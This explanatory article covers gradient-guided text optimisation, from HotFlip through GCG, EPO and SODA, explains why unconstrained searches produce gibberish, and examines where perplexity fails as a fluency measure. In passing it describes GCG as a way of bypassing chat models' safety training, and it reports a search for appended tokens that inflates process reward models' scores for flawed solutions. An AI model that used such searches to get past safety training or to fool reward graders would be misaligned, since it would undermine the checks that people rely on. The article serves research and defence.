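# Why optimised text turns unnatural, and what perplexity constraints do about it

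## Background: searching for text with a model's own gradients

Text optimisation is the automatic search for a string that maximises a number computed by a language model. The number might be the probability that a film-review classifier gives to the label "positive", the activity of one unit inside a network, or the likelihood of a particular reply. Researchers run such searches to find errors in classifiers, to explain their classifications, to learn what the internal parts of a model respond to, and to test whether a chat model's safety training can be bypassed. The resulting strings are usually gibberish, with word fragments, stray punctuation and several languages in a line. Much research therefore tries to keep the text readable, most often by steering the search towards strings that are predictable to a language model, as usually measured by perplexity.

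### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from the model's fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama, a family of models from Meta, has 32,000 tokens (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, *Prompts have evil twins*, 2023). Each token has an index. In an example from Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers*, the four tokens of "thanks for all the" have the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

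An index is only a label, and token 4001 need not resemble token 4000. The model therefore first replaces each index with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training and stored as a row of the embedding matrix. The whole method depends on writing this lookup as a multiplication. Each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every vocabulary item, with a 1 at the token's own index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's row. The result is the same, but unlike a lookup by row number, it can be differentiated, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2025). A string of n tokens becomes a matrix with n rows and one column per vocabulary item, and derivatives then give the effect of each entry on the model's output.

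With an image, the gradient would be nearly enough. A pixel is a brightness value, and raising it by a hundredth still gives an image. Vision researchers have used this freedom to synthesise pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron, a technique called feature visualisation. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) cites this technique as the inspiration for its own work on text. With text, a similarly small step from the token "thanks" might change its one-hot row to 0.98 of "thanks" and 0.02 of "magnet", which doesn't correspond to any string.

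One could optimise the embeddings as if they were pixels, then round each one to the nearest real token. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to apply feature visualisation to BERT, an early text model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, cite that work and note that rounding can fail because the optimised embeddings may activate the neuron strongly while the nearest tokens barely activate it. Their method, like most of those that follow, searches only among real tokens.

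### One gradient-guided swap

The problem is then to find the string t of n tokens that maximises a chosen target score f(t). Trying every string is infeasible, because Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^54 strings of twelve tokens. Even testing every single-token change to one such string, and keeping the best, would take about 384,000 runs of the model per step.

The gradient makes that plan computationally feasible. Suppose the current string is "the film was long" and f is a sentiment classifier's score for "positive". One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the derivative of f with respect to every entry of the one-hot matrix, which has four rows, each with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The derivative for "fun" in the fourth row is the rate at which f would rise as that entry increased from zero. Say it is 1.5, and the derivative for the current token,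 "long", is 0.3. The estimated effect of swapping "long" for "fun" is then 1.5 − 0.3 = +1.2. If the derivative for "dull" is −0.8, the estimate for that swap is −1.1.

The search uses these estimates to shortlist the k most promising tokens at each position. It then samples a batch of swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token, and runs the model on every resulting string to get its true score. For example, "fun" might add only 0.7 when the estimate was 1.2. The string with the highest true score becomes the current string, and the procedure repeats. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes a search of 3,000 such steps for a text prompt that matches a given picture.

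The true scores matter because a derivative describes an infinitesimal step, while a swap replaces one token with another. Cardoso and colleagues measured how rough the gradient's estimates are, using 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled swaps from shortlists of 1,024 tokens, kept those that raised the score, and checked where the gradient had ranked them. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly through the ranking, but the biggest gains came disproportionately from the top. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to whether a given swap will help, but it is useful because it occasionally puts an excellent candidate into the batch. Only running the model can then identify that candidate.

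A search that always takes the best single swap can also get stuck at a string that no single swap improves. In the same work, final scores from runs with the same starting prompt differed by a median of one fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text. Random sampling of swaps was enough to cause this gap.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced ranking swaps by one-hot gradients. It mostly changed single characters in news stories to mislead a topic classifier, and it picked each change using the gradient's estimate instead of running the model on every alternative. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the shortlist and the check. For one position at a time, it took the k tokens with the best estimates and ran the model on each. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou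 and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which draws candidates from all positions at every step, whereas AutoPrompt fixes the position in advance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a seemingly minor change that brings substantial gains at the same computational complexity.

GCG is now the standard unregularised search, meaning it maximises only the target score and gives no reward for natural text. Such searches produced unnatural text even before GCG. Shin and colleagues wanted a few words to place after a film review so that RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, would complete the line with a word matching the review's sentiment. The phrase they wrote themselves, "this movie was", gave 85.2% accuracy on the test set, while the one the search found, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", gave 91.4%. *Augmenting Text to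 Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) used GCG-style swaps to produce hard test sentences for translation software. Without constraints, the search found sentences that were hard to translate only because they were nonsense.

### Three uses of the same search

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues altered movie reviews to mislead a sentiment classifier. One review called "Enigma" a good name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier mislabel the review, although it was as hostile as before. Such a change produces an error only if the correct label stays the same, so they allowed swaps only between words of the same part of speech with very similar embeddings, and left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, one or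 two swaps could mislead the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

A counterfactual edit is a small change to a text that changes a model's output and so shows what the output depended on. How small and how natural the change must be is a separate question. For example, a classifier may change its label when "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie". Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the label ought to change, so the classifier has made no mistake, but the change still shows that its output depended on that word. Graham and colleagues apply the idea to a language model's next word. In one of their stories, a hiker checks the forecast, packs extra water and reaches the summit, where the model must choose between "triumphant" and "injured". Their search rewrote the middle sentence so that he "chose unsuitable gear", which favours "injured".

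Optimising the same target score f(t), the classifier's probability for some other label, can produce either an adversarial example or a counterfactual edit. The difference is whether the correct answer changes along with the model's. That depends on what the text means to a reader, which f(t) doesn't measure. If the text is gibberish, there may be no correct answer, so the result is neither a clear error nor much of an explanation.

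The remaining use is to study a model's internals rather than its output. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations, in the simplest case a single neuron. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. To see what a feature responds to, one can set f(t) to its activation and search for the prompt that maximises it. Thompson and colleagues did this for a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open research model. The neuron responds to "for example" and "i.e.", which a scan of ordinary text would also have revealed. The search also found combinations such as "i.e. for example", which activate the neuron more strongly than either phrase, and the misspelling "exmaple", which one would otherwise have to search a large corpus to find. This use involves no right or wrong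 labels, but the prompt has to mean something to the person studying the neuron. The most useful finds are slightly unusual text, so a search that allowed only ordinary sentences would miss them.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and the penalised objective

Each of these uses needs a way to score how natural a string is, and a language model's probabilities provide one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur gives the probability of the whole string. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about three guys standing on a sidewalk, which is far more probable than the same words in scrambled order.

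Raw probability shrinks with every added token, so long strings would always look worse than short ones. Cross-entropy removes the effect of length by averaging. For a string t of n tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities:

H(t) = −(1/n) × (ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁))

Here p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on along the string. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy:

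PPL(t) = exp(H(t))

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of "thanks for all the" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 4.61. Dividing by four gives a cross-entropy of 1.15 nats, and exp(1.15) is a perplexity of about 3.2. If "magnet" replaces the final "the" and has a probability of 0.00008, the last term becomes 9.43. The cross-entropy then rises to 3.45 nats and the perplexity increases tenfold, to about 32.

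Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely choices. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language whose only words are three colours, all equally likely at every point; any string in it has a perplexity of 3. Some authors state cross-entropy in bits, using logarithms to base 2. Lascarides's *FNLP lecture 6* converts 6 bits into a perplexity of 2^6 = 64, equivalent to an even choice among 64 outcomes. In nats the same cross-entropy is 4.16. Thompson and colleagues found that twelve-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, average 3.7 nats under Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1. An ordinary short snippet therefore has a perplexity of around 40, and 120 is not unusual, since it is only about one standard deviation above the mean in nats.

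The language model that supplies these probabilities, called the reference model, may be the model under study or a different one. In Thompson and colleagues' method, the two models must tokenise text the same way, because the search needs gradients from both with respect to the same one-hot matrix.

To make a search prefer natural text, one subtracts the cross-entropy from the target score:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

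The subtracted term is the fluency penalty, and the fluency weight λ sets how strongly it counts. The swap procedure stays the same, with L in place of f. Suppose that ending the string in "magnet" instead of "the" raises the target score from 5 to 6 but adds 2.30 nats of cross-entropy. At λ = 0.2 the penalty grows by 0.46, so the swap raises L. At λ = 1 the penalty grows by 2.30, so the swap lowers L. The two endings tie at a λ of about 0.43. With λ = 0 the objective is the same as GCG's. Thompson and colleagues' algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), searches at several fluency weights at once.

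## Why a search without a fluency term leaves natural language

An unregularised search neither rewards nor penalises strange wording, yet its results are almost always strange. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to fluent language filling only a small part of the space of possible prompts, with nothing in the objective to keep the search there. Their explanation also requires that models respond strongly to strings outside natural language, since otherwise the search would gain nothing by going there, and that the search come across such strings before it finds equally good natural ones. There is evidence for all three premises, but each faces an objection that affects how much worse we should expect a search to do on its objective under a fluency constraint.

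### Natural text is a tiny share of all strings

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^12 strings of twelve tokens, or about 2 × 10^56. Cross-entropy gives an estimate of how many of these are ordinary text. Twelve-token extracts from the Pile average 3.7 nats per token under Pythia-12B, so a typical extract has a probability of exp(−12 × 3.7), or about 5 × 10^−20. If every typical extract had exactly this probability, there would be about 2 × 10^19 of them, because their probabilities would sum to about 1. Natural text would then make up about one string in 10^37.

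This estimate assumes that Pythia's probabilities match the real frequencies of text and that typical strings are about equally likely. The second assumption is rough for such short strings, because extracts vary widely in cross-entropy, but calculating an upper limit avoids it. Thompson and colleagues count prompts with a cross-entropy of up to about 5.9 nats, two standard deviations above the mean, as normal. Each such string has a probability of at least exp(−12 × 5.9). Since probabilities add up to 1, there can be at most 6 × 10^30 of them, which is still fewer than one string in 10^25. The share shrinks as strings get longer, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000 but the number of typical ones by only about 40.

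The rarity of natural text only predicts what a random draw would find, and the search doesn't draw at random. If the target score were low cross-entropy, the same swaps would move towards natural text, however rare it is. Rarity therefore matters only in combination with the score. If a gibberish string is about as likely to score highly as a natural one, nearly all high-scoring strings will be gibberish. Whether it is that likely depends on how models respond to gibberish.

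### Models respond to text unlike their training data

Training shapes a model's behaviour on natural text but leaves its behaviour on other strings largely unconstrained. Models respond to gibberish in specific and even useful ways, so a search can raise its score with unnatural text. If models responded weakly to anything unfamiliar, the search would have to return to natural text.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, turned short passages into gibberish and asked models ordinary questions about them. The passages concerned invented entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory. To garble a passage, the researchers shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks and made GCG-style swaps. The swaps were chosen to raise the probability that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate the string back into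 the original. Five other models answered 98% of the questions correctly from the natural passages, 80% from the optimised gibberish, and 54% from passages that had only been shuffled and given exclamation marks. On easy arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The swaps had therefore added information that models outside the search could use, without making the text readable.

These strings are less strange than they look, because they keep many words of the original passage. When Duan and colleagues barred those words from the search, the results were much worse. They also removed tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's final layer. Tokens from the original passage mostly had large effects, and the others mostly small ones.

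Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found a similar pattern without asking for a translation. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce one exact continuation, and analysed 208 successful cases. In one, the continuation was "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The natural prompt introduced a magazine critic's words and ended with an opening quotation mark. The garbled prompt that GCG found contained the word "critics" and ended with the same mark. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the garbled prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first was typically about as frequent as pairs in ordinary text.

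Some of the gibberish had no effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, removing an average of 2.6 of the ten tokens from those prompts. The search had to fill all ten positions, and its objective did not favour natural words in the spare ones. Some of the remaining tokens could be replaced by many unrelated ones and work equally well, while others could be replaced only by closely related ones, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

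These findings may not be peculiar to gibberish. The same researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts and still get the same continuation. The last token was again the most important. A garbled prompt may therefore work largely through the same few words that would make a natural prompt work. This changes the premise without refuting it, because if much of a sentence's grammar has little effect on the output, a string without that grammar can score just as well. Word order still matters, since shuffling the tokens before the last one changed the continuation almost completely for both kinds of prompt.

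Garbled and natural prompts produce different internal activations even when they lead to similar outputs. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared such prompts in 17 open models. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two kinds using a few activations. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions diverged in the middle layers and became similar again only in the last few. The researchers also trained a small model on children's stories, using a vocabulary of whole words so that no word fragments could appear. The search still produced word lists, such as one beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" in place of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass.

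Most tokens in these prompts were rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possible explanation is that most of a vocabulary consists of rare tokens, so a search that samples from all of it will mostly pick rare ones even if they have no advantage. The measured token frequencies are consistent with this. On a scale where 1 means all tokens occur equally often, the garbled prompts for the story model scored 0.90 and the natural ones 0.71.

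Newer evidence suggests that a model can identify gibberish and still respond to it at length. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes replies to short strings of mixed scripts that contain no clear request. The model often states that the prompt is unreadable and names a sensible reaction, such as asking for clarification, but then continues anyway. In some replies it invents a task, and in others it repeats one phrase up to the length limit. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

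### The swaps take no account of the neighbouring words

GCG shortlists tokens only by their estimated effect on the target score, regardless of how well they fit the surrounding words. Ordinary short text has a perplexity of about 40, so roughly 40 of the 50,000 tokens, or one in 1,250, are plausible at a given place. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested a batch of 256 swaps at each step. If the shortlists include plausible tokens no more often than chance would, only about one batch in five will contain a swap that keeps the text natural. GCG keeps that swap only if it scores highest in its batch.

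These odds apply to a string that is still fluent, and they get worse as the string deteriorates. In a natural sentence, the neighbouring words determine what would fit. Once several of them are noise, hardly any single swap can restore a sentence, and replacing a two-token word one token at a time usually produces a non-word along the way.

The gradient depends on context, since the model computes it with the whole string in place. If a neuron responds to a particular phrase, the gradient can favour the token that completes it. More importantly, random proposals are harmless if the score rejects the bad ones. Random proposals explain how a search leaves natural language, but not why it stays outside if a natural string would score better.

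### Higher-scoring, or only easier to reach

Suppose a search for text that a classifier labels "positive" ends in gibberish with a score of 0.99, while the best sentence anyone has tried scores 0.95. Either no natural text reaches 0.99, or some does and the search missed it. We can't tell which from the scores alone. In the first case, a fluency constraint must lower the score, however good the search is, but in the second, a better search could find text that is both natural and high-scoring.

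Gibberish probably has some real advantage in many tasks, because the best of all strings can't score lower than the best natural one. The neuron that responds most strongly to "i.e. for example" is a mild case, since people rarely write the two phrases together. The size of the advantage is hard to measure, because a search returns only the best strings it finds, and Thompson and colleagues report that both GCG and EPO often get stuck. Separating the two explanations requires a task whose best string is known beforehand.

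### Evil twins: a search with a known answer

Melamed and colleagues created such a task in *Prompts have evil twins*. They took 100 natural prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models, and had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 documents in response to each. The search then had to find a prompt that made those documents as probable as possible. If p* is the original prompt and p is a candidate, the distance between them is

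d(p*, p) = the average over the documents of [ln P(document | p*) − ln P(document | p)]

This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A value of 14 means that a document's log-probability is on average 14 lower under the candidate prompt than under the original. The true divergence is zero if both prompts give every document the same probability, and positive otherwise. Apart from sampling luck, therefore, no candidate can score better than the original prompt, which is ordinary English.

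For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the documents and asked for prompts that could have produced them. They highlight five cases:

| Original prompt | Divergence of GPT-4's reconstruction | Divergence of the search's garbled string |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |
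| Identify the associations to the following word: eternity. | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |

For star formation, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The search found a string ending in "cation of stars efect", which had an effect much closer to the original prompt's. The gibberish scored higher than GPT-4's suggestion, but it doesn't score higher than all natural text. The original prompts are natural too, and their divergence is zero. Across the 100 tasks, they beat every result of the searches without a fluency penalty.

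The search's results depended on where it started, which also shows that it did not reliably find the best string. When it started from arbitrary tokens, its result beat GPT-4's suggestion on only 54% of the prompts. When it started from a GPT-4 suggestion, known as a warm start, it beat GPT-4's suggestions on 92% and the results from arbitrary tokens on 90%. The search can get stuck at a fluent string as well as at a garbled one. In one case, about the meaning of a quotation, it left GPT-4's suggestion unchanged at a divergence of 1.2, although the original prompt would have scored zero.

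Melamed and colleagues then added a fluency penalty. The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens, but the unpenalised warm start came closer to the original on 70% of the prompts. This looks like evidence that natural text costs performance. However, with the target score f = −d, the penalised objective is

L(p) = −d(p*, p) − λ × H(p)

The original prompt has the lowest possible divergence and, as plain English, almost certainly a lower cross-entropy than the garbled strings. It therefore scores higher on the objective than they do at every fluency weight, including zero. Both versions of the search missed a string that was better on both measures, so the 70% result reflects a weakness of the search rather than an unavoidable trade-off. The penalty probably made the search harder, because moving from one fluent sentence to another by single swaps usually requires passing through less fluent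 strings. This difficulty affects anyone who uses this algorithm, but another algorithm might avoid it.

The 70% figure is also noisy, because each run drew its warm start at random from five GPT-4 suggestions. For the question of when atomic weapons were first used, the unpenalised run started at a divergence of 28.3 and ended at 4.4, while the penalised run started at 6.3 and ended at 0.7. For a customer-service prompt, both runs started from the same text, with a divergence of 8.6, and the unpenalised run ended at 0.9 while the penalised run ended at 1.7. The random draws give neither method an advantage over 100 prompts, but they make individual comparisons unreliable.

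Another variant removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that occur in a sample of English text. It beat the unrestricted warm start on 56% of the prompts, a difference that is not statistically significant. Foreign words and unusual characters were therefore not needed for a high score, but removing them did not turn the results into sentences.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them, optimised on Vicuna-7B, to open and commercial models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro received the top rating on 75 prompts, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. Strings that relied on quirks of Vicuna should have failed on other companies' models, so this transfer suggests that the prompts carry some of the original's content in a form that many models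 can use, as expected from a search that recovered part of the prompt and then got stuck.

The remaining tokens may not be mere leftovers. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown token, the output generally changed more for garbled prompts than for natural ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried deletion and thousands of different replacements, and found many that made no difference. The two results are compatible if odd tokens often affect the output, but other tokens could have the same effect.

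### What a stronger search finds

If the search is the problem, a better search should recover natural text without a fluency penalty. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested this on a related task in *GPT, But Backwards*. They gave a small model (33 million parameters) an input of up to ten tokens, recorded the probability it assigned to every possible next token, and searched for the input that had produced those probabilities. No other input reproduced them in their tests, so this task also has a known best answer.

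The SODA method gives every vocabulary token an adjustable weight at every position and improves all the weights together by gradient descent, rather than testing individual swaps. After each step it shrinks the weights towards zero so that early choices don't become fixed, and it periodically resets the process. It also takes the highest-weighted token at each position and checks whether the resulting string reproduces the output. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of inputs made of random tokens, compared with 11.8% for GCG with the same target score and a similar amount of computing time.

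Without a fluency penalty, SODA recovered 95.7% of inputs taken from the kind of children's stories the model was trained on, and with one it recovered 98.1%. On random inputs, the penalty reduced recovery from 79.5% to 75.3%, as expected when the right answer is itself gibberish. Even without the penalty, natural inputs were easier to find than random strings, although natural text is an extremely small share of the search space. Skapars and colleagues say this is probably because the output probabilities contain more information about inputs of a familiar kind.

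This success depends on a target score that identifies the input. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA only the text of 25 output tokens, without probabilities, it recovered 3.6% of the random inputs, because many different inputs can produce the same text. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) also found that more information helps. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, they used next-token probabilities from several steps of the output, which in one case raised the exact recovery of hidden prompts from 17% to 60%.

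Most target scores in this field resemble the text-only case. Countless strings can give a classifier 99% confidence in a label or strongly activate a neuron. If natural and unnatural strings score about equally well, nothing steers even an excellent search toward the natural ones, and the unnatural ones are far more numerous. A better search would then still need a fluency term to pick out readable text among the high-scoring strings, but adding that term might lower the target score only slightly.

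Even when a search can use a model's internal activations, its success depends heavily on the method. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method that recovered every 20-token prompt exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, while an older gradient-based prompt search recovered none. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that exact recovery on a collection of web text rose from 66.9% to 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. When the narrower search chose the wrong token, the correct one was usually near the top of its list. The 2025 method had an easier task than GCG, because activations at every position let it recover one token at a time. SODA works on short inputs, but its success rate on random inputs to the small story model fell to 13.6% at ten tokens.

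### Real tokens don't make fluent text

Adding a regularisation term to the objective doesn't produce natural text unless the term measures how well the tokens fit together. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. They searched for tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it.

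Like SODA, the search works with a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. Such a mixture isn't text, so the researchers subtracted an entropy term:

Ω = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p(i, v) × ln p(i, v)

Here p(i, v) is the weight of vocabulary item v at position i. A position split evenly between "thus" and "magnet" contributes 0.69, and a position with all its weight on one token contributes 0. Gradually increasing the importance of this term forces the weight at each position onto a single token. The formula resembles cross-entropy, but it doesn't include the probability of a token given the previous ones, so "Thus magnet of thus" has an entropy of zero, the same as any fluent sentence.

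For Skywork-1.5B, a small process reward model, 100 optimised tokens raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.237 to 0.954. On eight solutions to problems from a later year's competition, the same tokens raised it from 0.305 to 0.924. The sequences consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The search chose words that the model rewards, but no term in the objective favours arranging them into sentences. The search worked much less well on two 7-billion-parameter models. It raised the score from Skywork's model only from 0.287 to 0.352, and 100 tokens lowered the score from Qwen's model from 0.658 to 0.437.

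Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model to write solutions that these reward models would score highly. Its text stayed natural because it started out as a language model and chose each token based on the previous ones. When Skywork-1.5B scored the solutions, the average score rose above 0.8, though at most 3–4% of the answers were correct. With Qwen's model, it reached the maximum score of 1.0 by writing only an ordinary English sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The gradient search didn't come close to that score, although the comparison is imperfect because the trained model wrote the whole solution, while the search had to add tokens to a flawed one.

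## Perplexity as a measure of fluency, and where it misleads

Fluency penalties usually use perplexity because a language model can compute it in one pass and the search can use its gradient. But perplexity measures how predictable a text is to one particular model, and predictable text isn't always fluent.

### Fluency, grammar, meaning and context

Fluency is how naturally a text reads, given its grammar, spelling, word choice and style. Grammaticality is narrower, since it depends only on whether a string follows the rules of the language. For example, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which people recognise as grammatical although it makes no sense.

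A sentence can also be fluent and meaningful but out of place. "The bank opens at nine on weekdays" is natural English, but it doesn't belong in the middle of a story about a hike. Perplexity can reflect this only if the model scores the sentence with the earlier part of the story as context. Without that context, the sentence gets the same perplexity in every story.

Perplexity doesn't measure how similar an edited text is to the original, because its formula doesn't include the original. Counterfactual edits depend on that similarity. Replacing a hostile film review with a pleasant remark about the weather might change a classifier's label and keep perplexity low, but it wouldn't show which part of the review the label depended on. A search for small edits therefore needs a separate limit on how much the text may change.

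Hu and colleagues explain why even grammar is hard to read off from probability. In their framework, a writer has a message m to express and usually does so correctly, but sometimes makes errors. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors possible at each step. Counting only the most likely message behind a string, a string with d errors has a probability of about

P(string) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × (ε / K)^d

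If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, each error makes the string 1,000 times less probable. A correct sentence with a rare message is then less probable than a sentence with one error whose message is 5,000 times more common. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Rare names have the same effect. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct, but a model could reasonably assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself", because "he" is a far more common subject.

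Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, scored them with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, and calculated how often a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. None of the five scoring methods they tried exceeded 0.75, including the average log-probability per token, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. When the two sentences were versions of each other, the models preferred the grammatical one about 80% of the time. Candidates in a search resemble these pairs because they differ by one token, but most swaps also change the message.

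### Repetition and other hard cases

Perplexity fails most clearly as a measure of fluency when text repeats itself. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model assigns high probability to further repeats. Suppose the first ten tokens of a text average 5 nats each, and the text then repeats them three times at 0.1 nats per token. The average falls to 1.3 nats, and the perplexity falls from 148 to less than 4.

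Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested how repetition affects perplexity on 2,786 texts from high-quality Wikipedia articles, with GPT-2 Large as the reference model. Adding twelve more copies of each text's last ten tokens reduced the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8. A few extreme texts inflate the first average, but even one extra copy lowered the perplexity of about 98% of the texts. Repeating only the last token once, however, raised the perplexity of 70% of them, because a single repeat is hard to predict. More repeats form a predictable pattern, and after nine, perplexity was higher than before in fewer than 1% of the texts.

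The same thing happens in text that models write themselves. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. The methods included prompting, further training and steering, which alters the model's internal activations as it writes. A separate model, OLMo2-13B, supplied the perplexities of five examples:

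| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 | 1.46 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 1.64 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 | 2.67 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 | 2.86 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 3.92 |

The repetition has the lowest perplexity and a well-formed question has the highest. The question is short, and "carrot" is an unusual word to put after "the sound of the". *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a similar mismatch in text from models with altered activations. Perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B did not agree with the coherence scores, and the paper suggests that repetition was again the cause.

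Perplexity also penalises original writing. Macocco and colleagues further trained one model on sentences about socks, and it described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". They found that text from models trained this way often had higher perplexity because its style was more complex, not because it was less fluent.

Perplexity can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making symbolic text look more fluent than ordinary prose. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) reports that mathematical text usually had a lower perplexity than ordinary language under three models. Formulas follow strict rules, which makes many of their symbols easy to predict. Much code is probably similar, because brackets have to close and variable names recur, although a new name or a random key is hard to predict. A search that penalises high perplexity could therefore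 drift into code or formulas, which may be natural in their own right but are of little use to someone who wants a readable sentence.

For other languages, the result depends on what the reference model has learned. Hu and colleagues scored Chinese sentences with models trained on Chinese. A model trained almost entirely on English would assign a low probability to an ordinary Chinese sentence, so a limit based on that model would reject it. A multilingual model may fail to flag a string that changes language halfway through. It may assign a low probability only at the change and higher probabilities to the words that follow, so the average perplexity may hardly rise.

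### Length, tokeniser and reference model

The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because they have little or no context. They can dominate the average in a short text but hardly affect it in a long one. Wang and colleagues found that most Wikipedia sentences shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, even though the writing was good. In one of their examples, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 (17 tokens) and 187.9 (10 tokens) when measured separately, but 60.6 when measured together.

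The first sentence has a total cross-entropy of 17 × ln 77.3, or about 74 nats, and the two together have 27 × ln 60.6, or about 111. The second sentence therefore adds 37 nats when it follows the first, an average of 3.7 per token and a perplexity of about 40. Without the first sentence, the perplexity of the same ten tokens is more than four times as high. Removing only the final punctuation mark also raised the average perplexity of the Wikipedia texts from 169 to 280, with the largest changes in short sentences.

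A perplexity is only meaningful in comparison with text of the same length. For Thompson and colleagues' twelve-token extracts from the Pile, one standard deviation above the mean is 3.7 + 1.1 = 4.8 nats, which gives a perplexity of exp(4.8), or about 121, compared with a typical 40. Every additional 1.1 nats multiplies the perplexity by exp(1.1), or about 3, so at two standard deviations it is about 365. If the cross-entropies roughly follow a bell curve, about one extract in six has a perplexity above 121, so that value is not extreme for text this short.

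Random extracts from web pages usually begin and end in the middle of a sentence, so a prompt with a typical perplexity for its length may be no more complete than one of these extracts. Optimised text can also read badly even when its perplexity is low.

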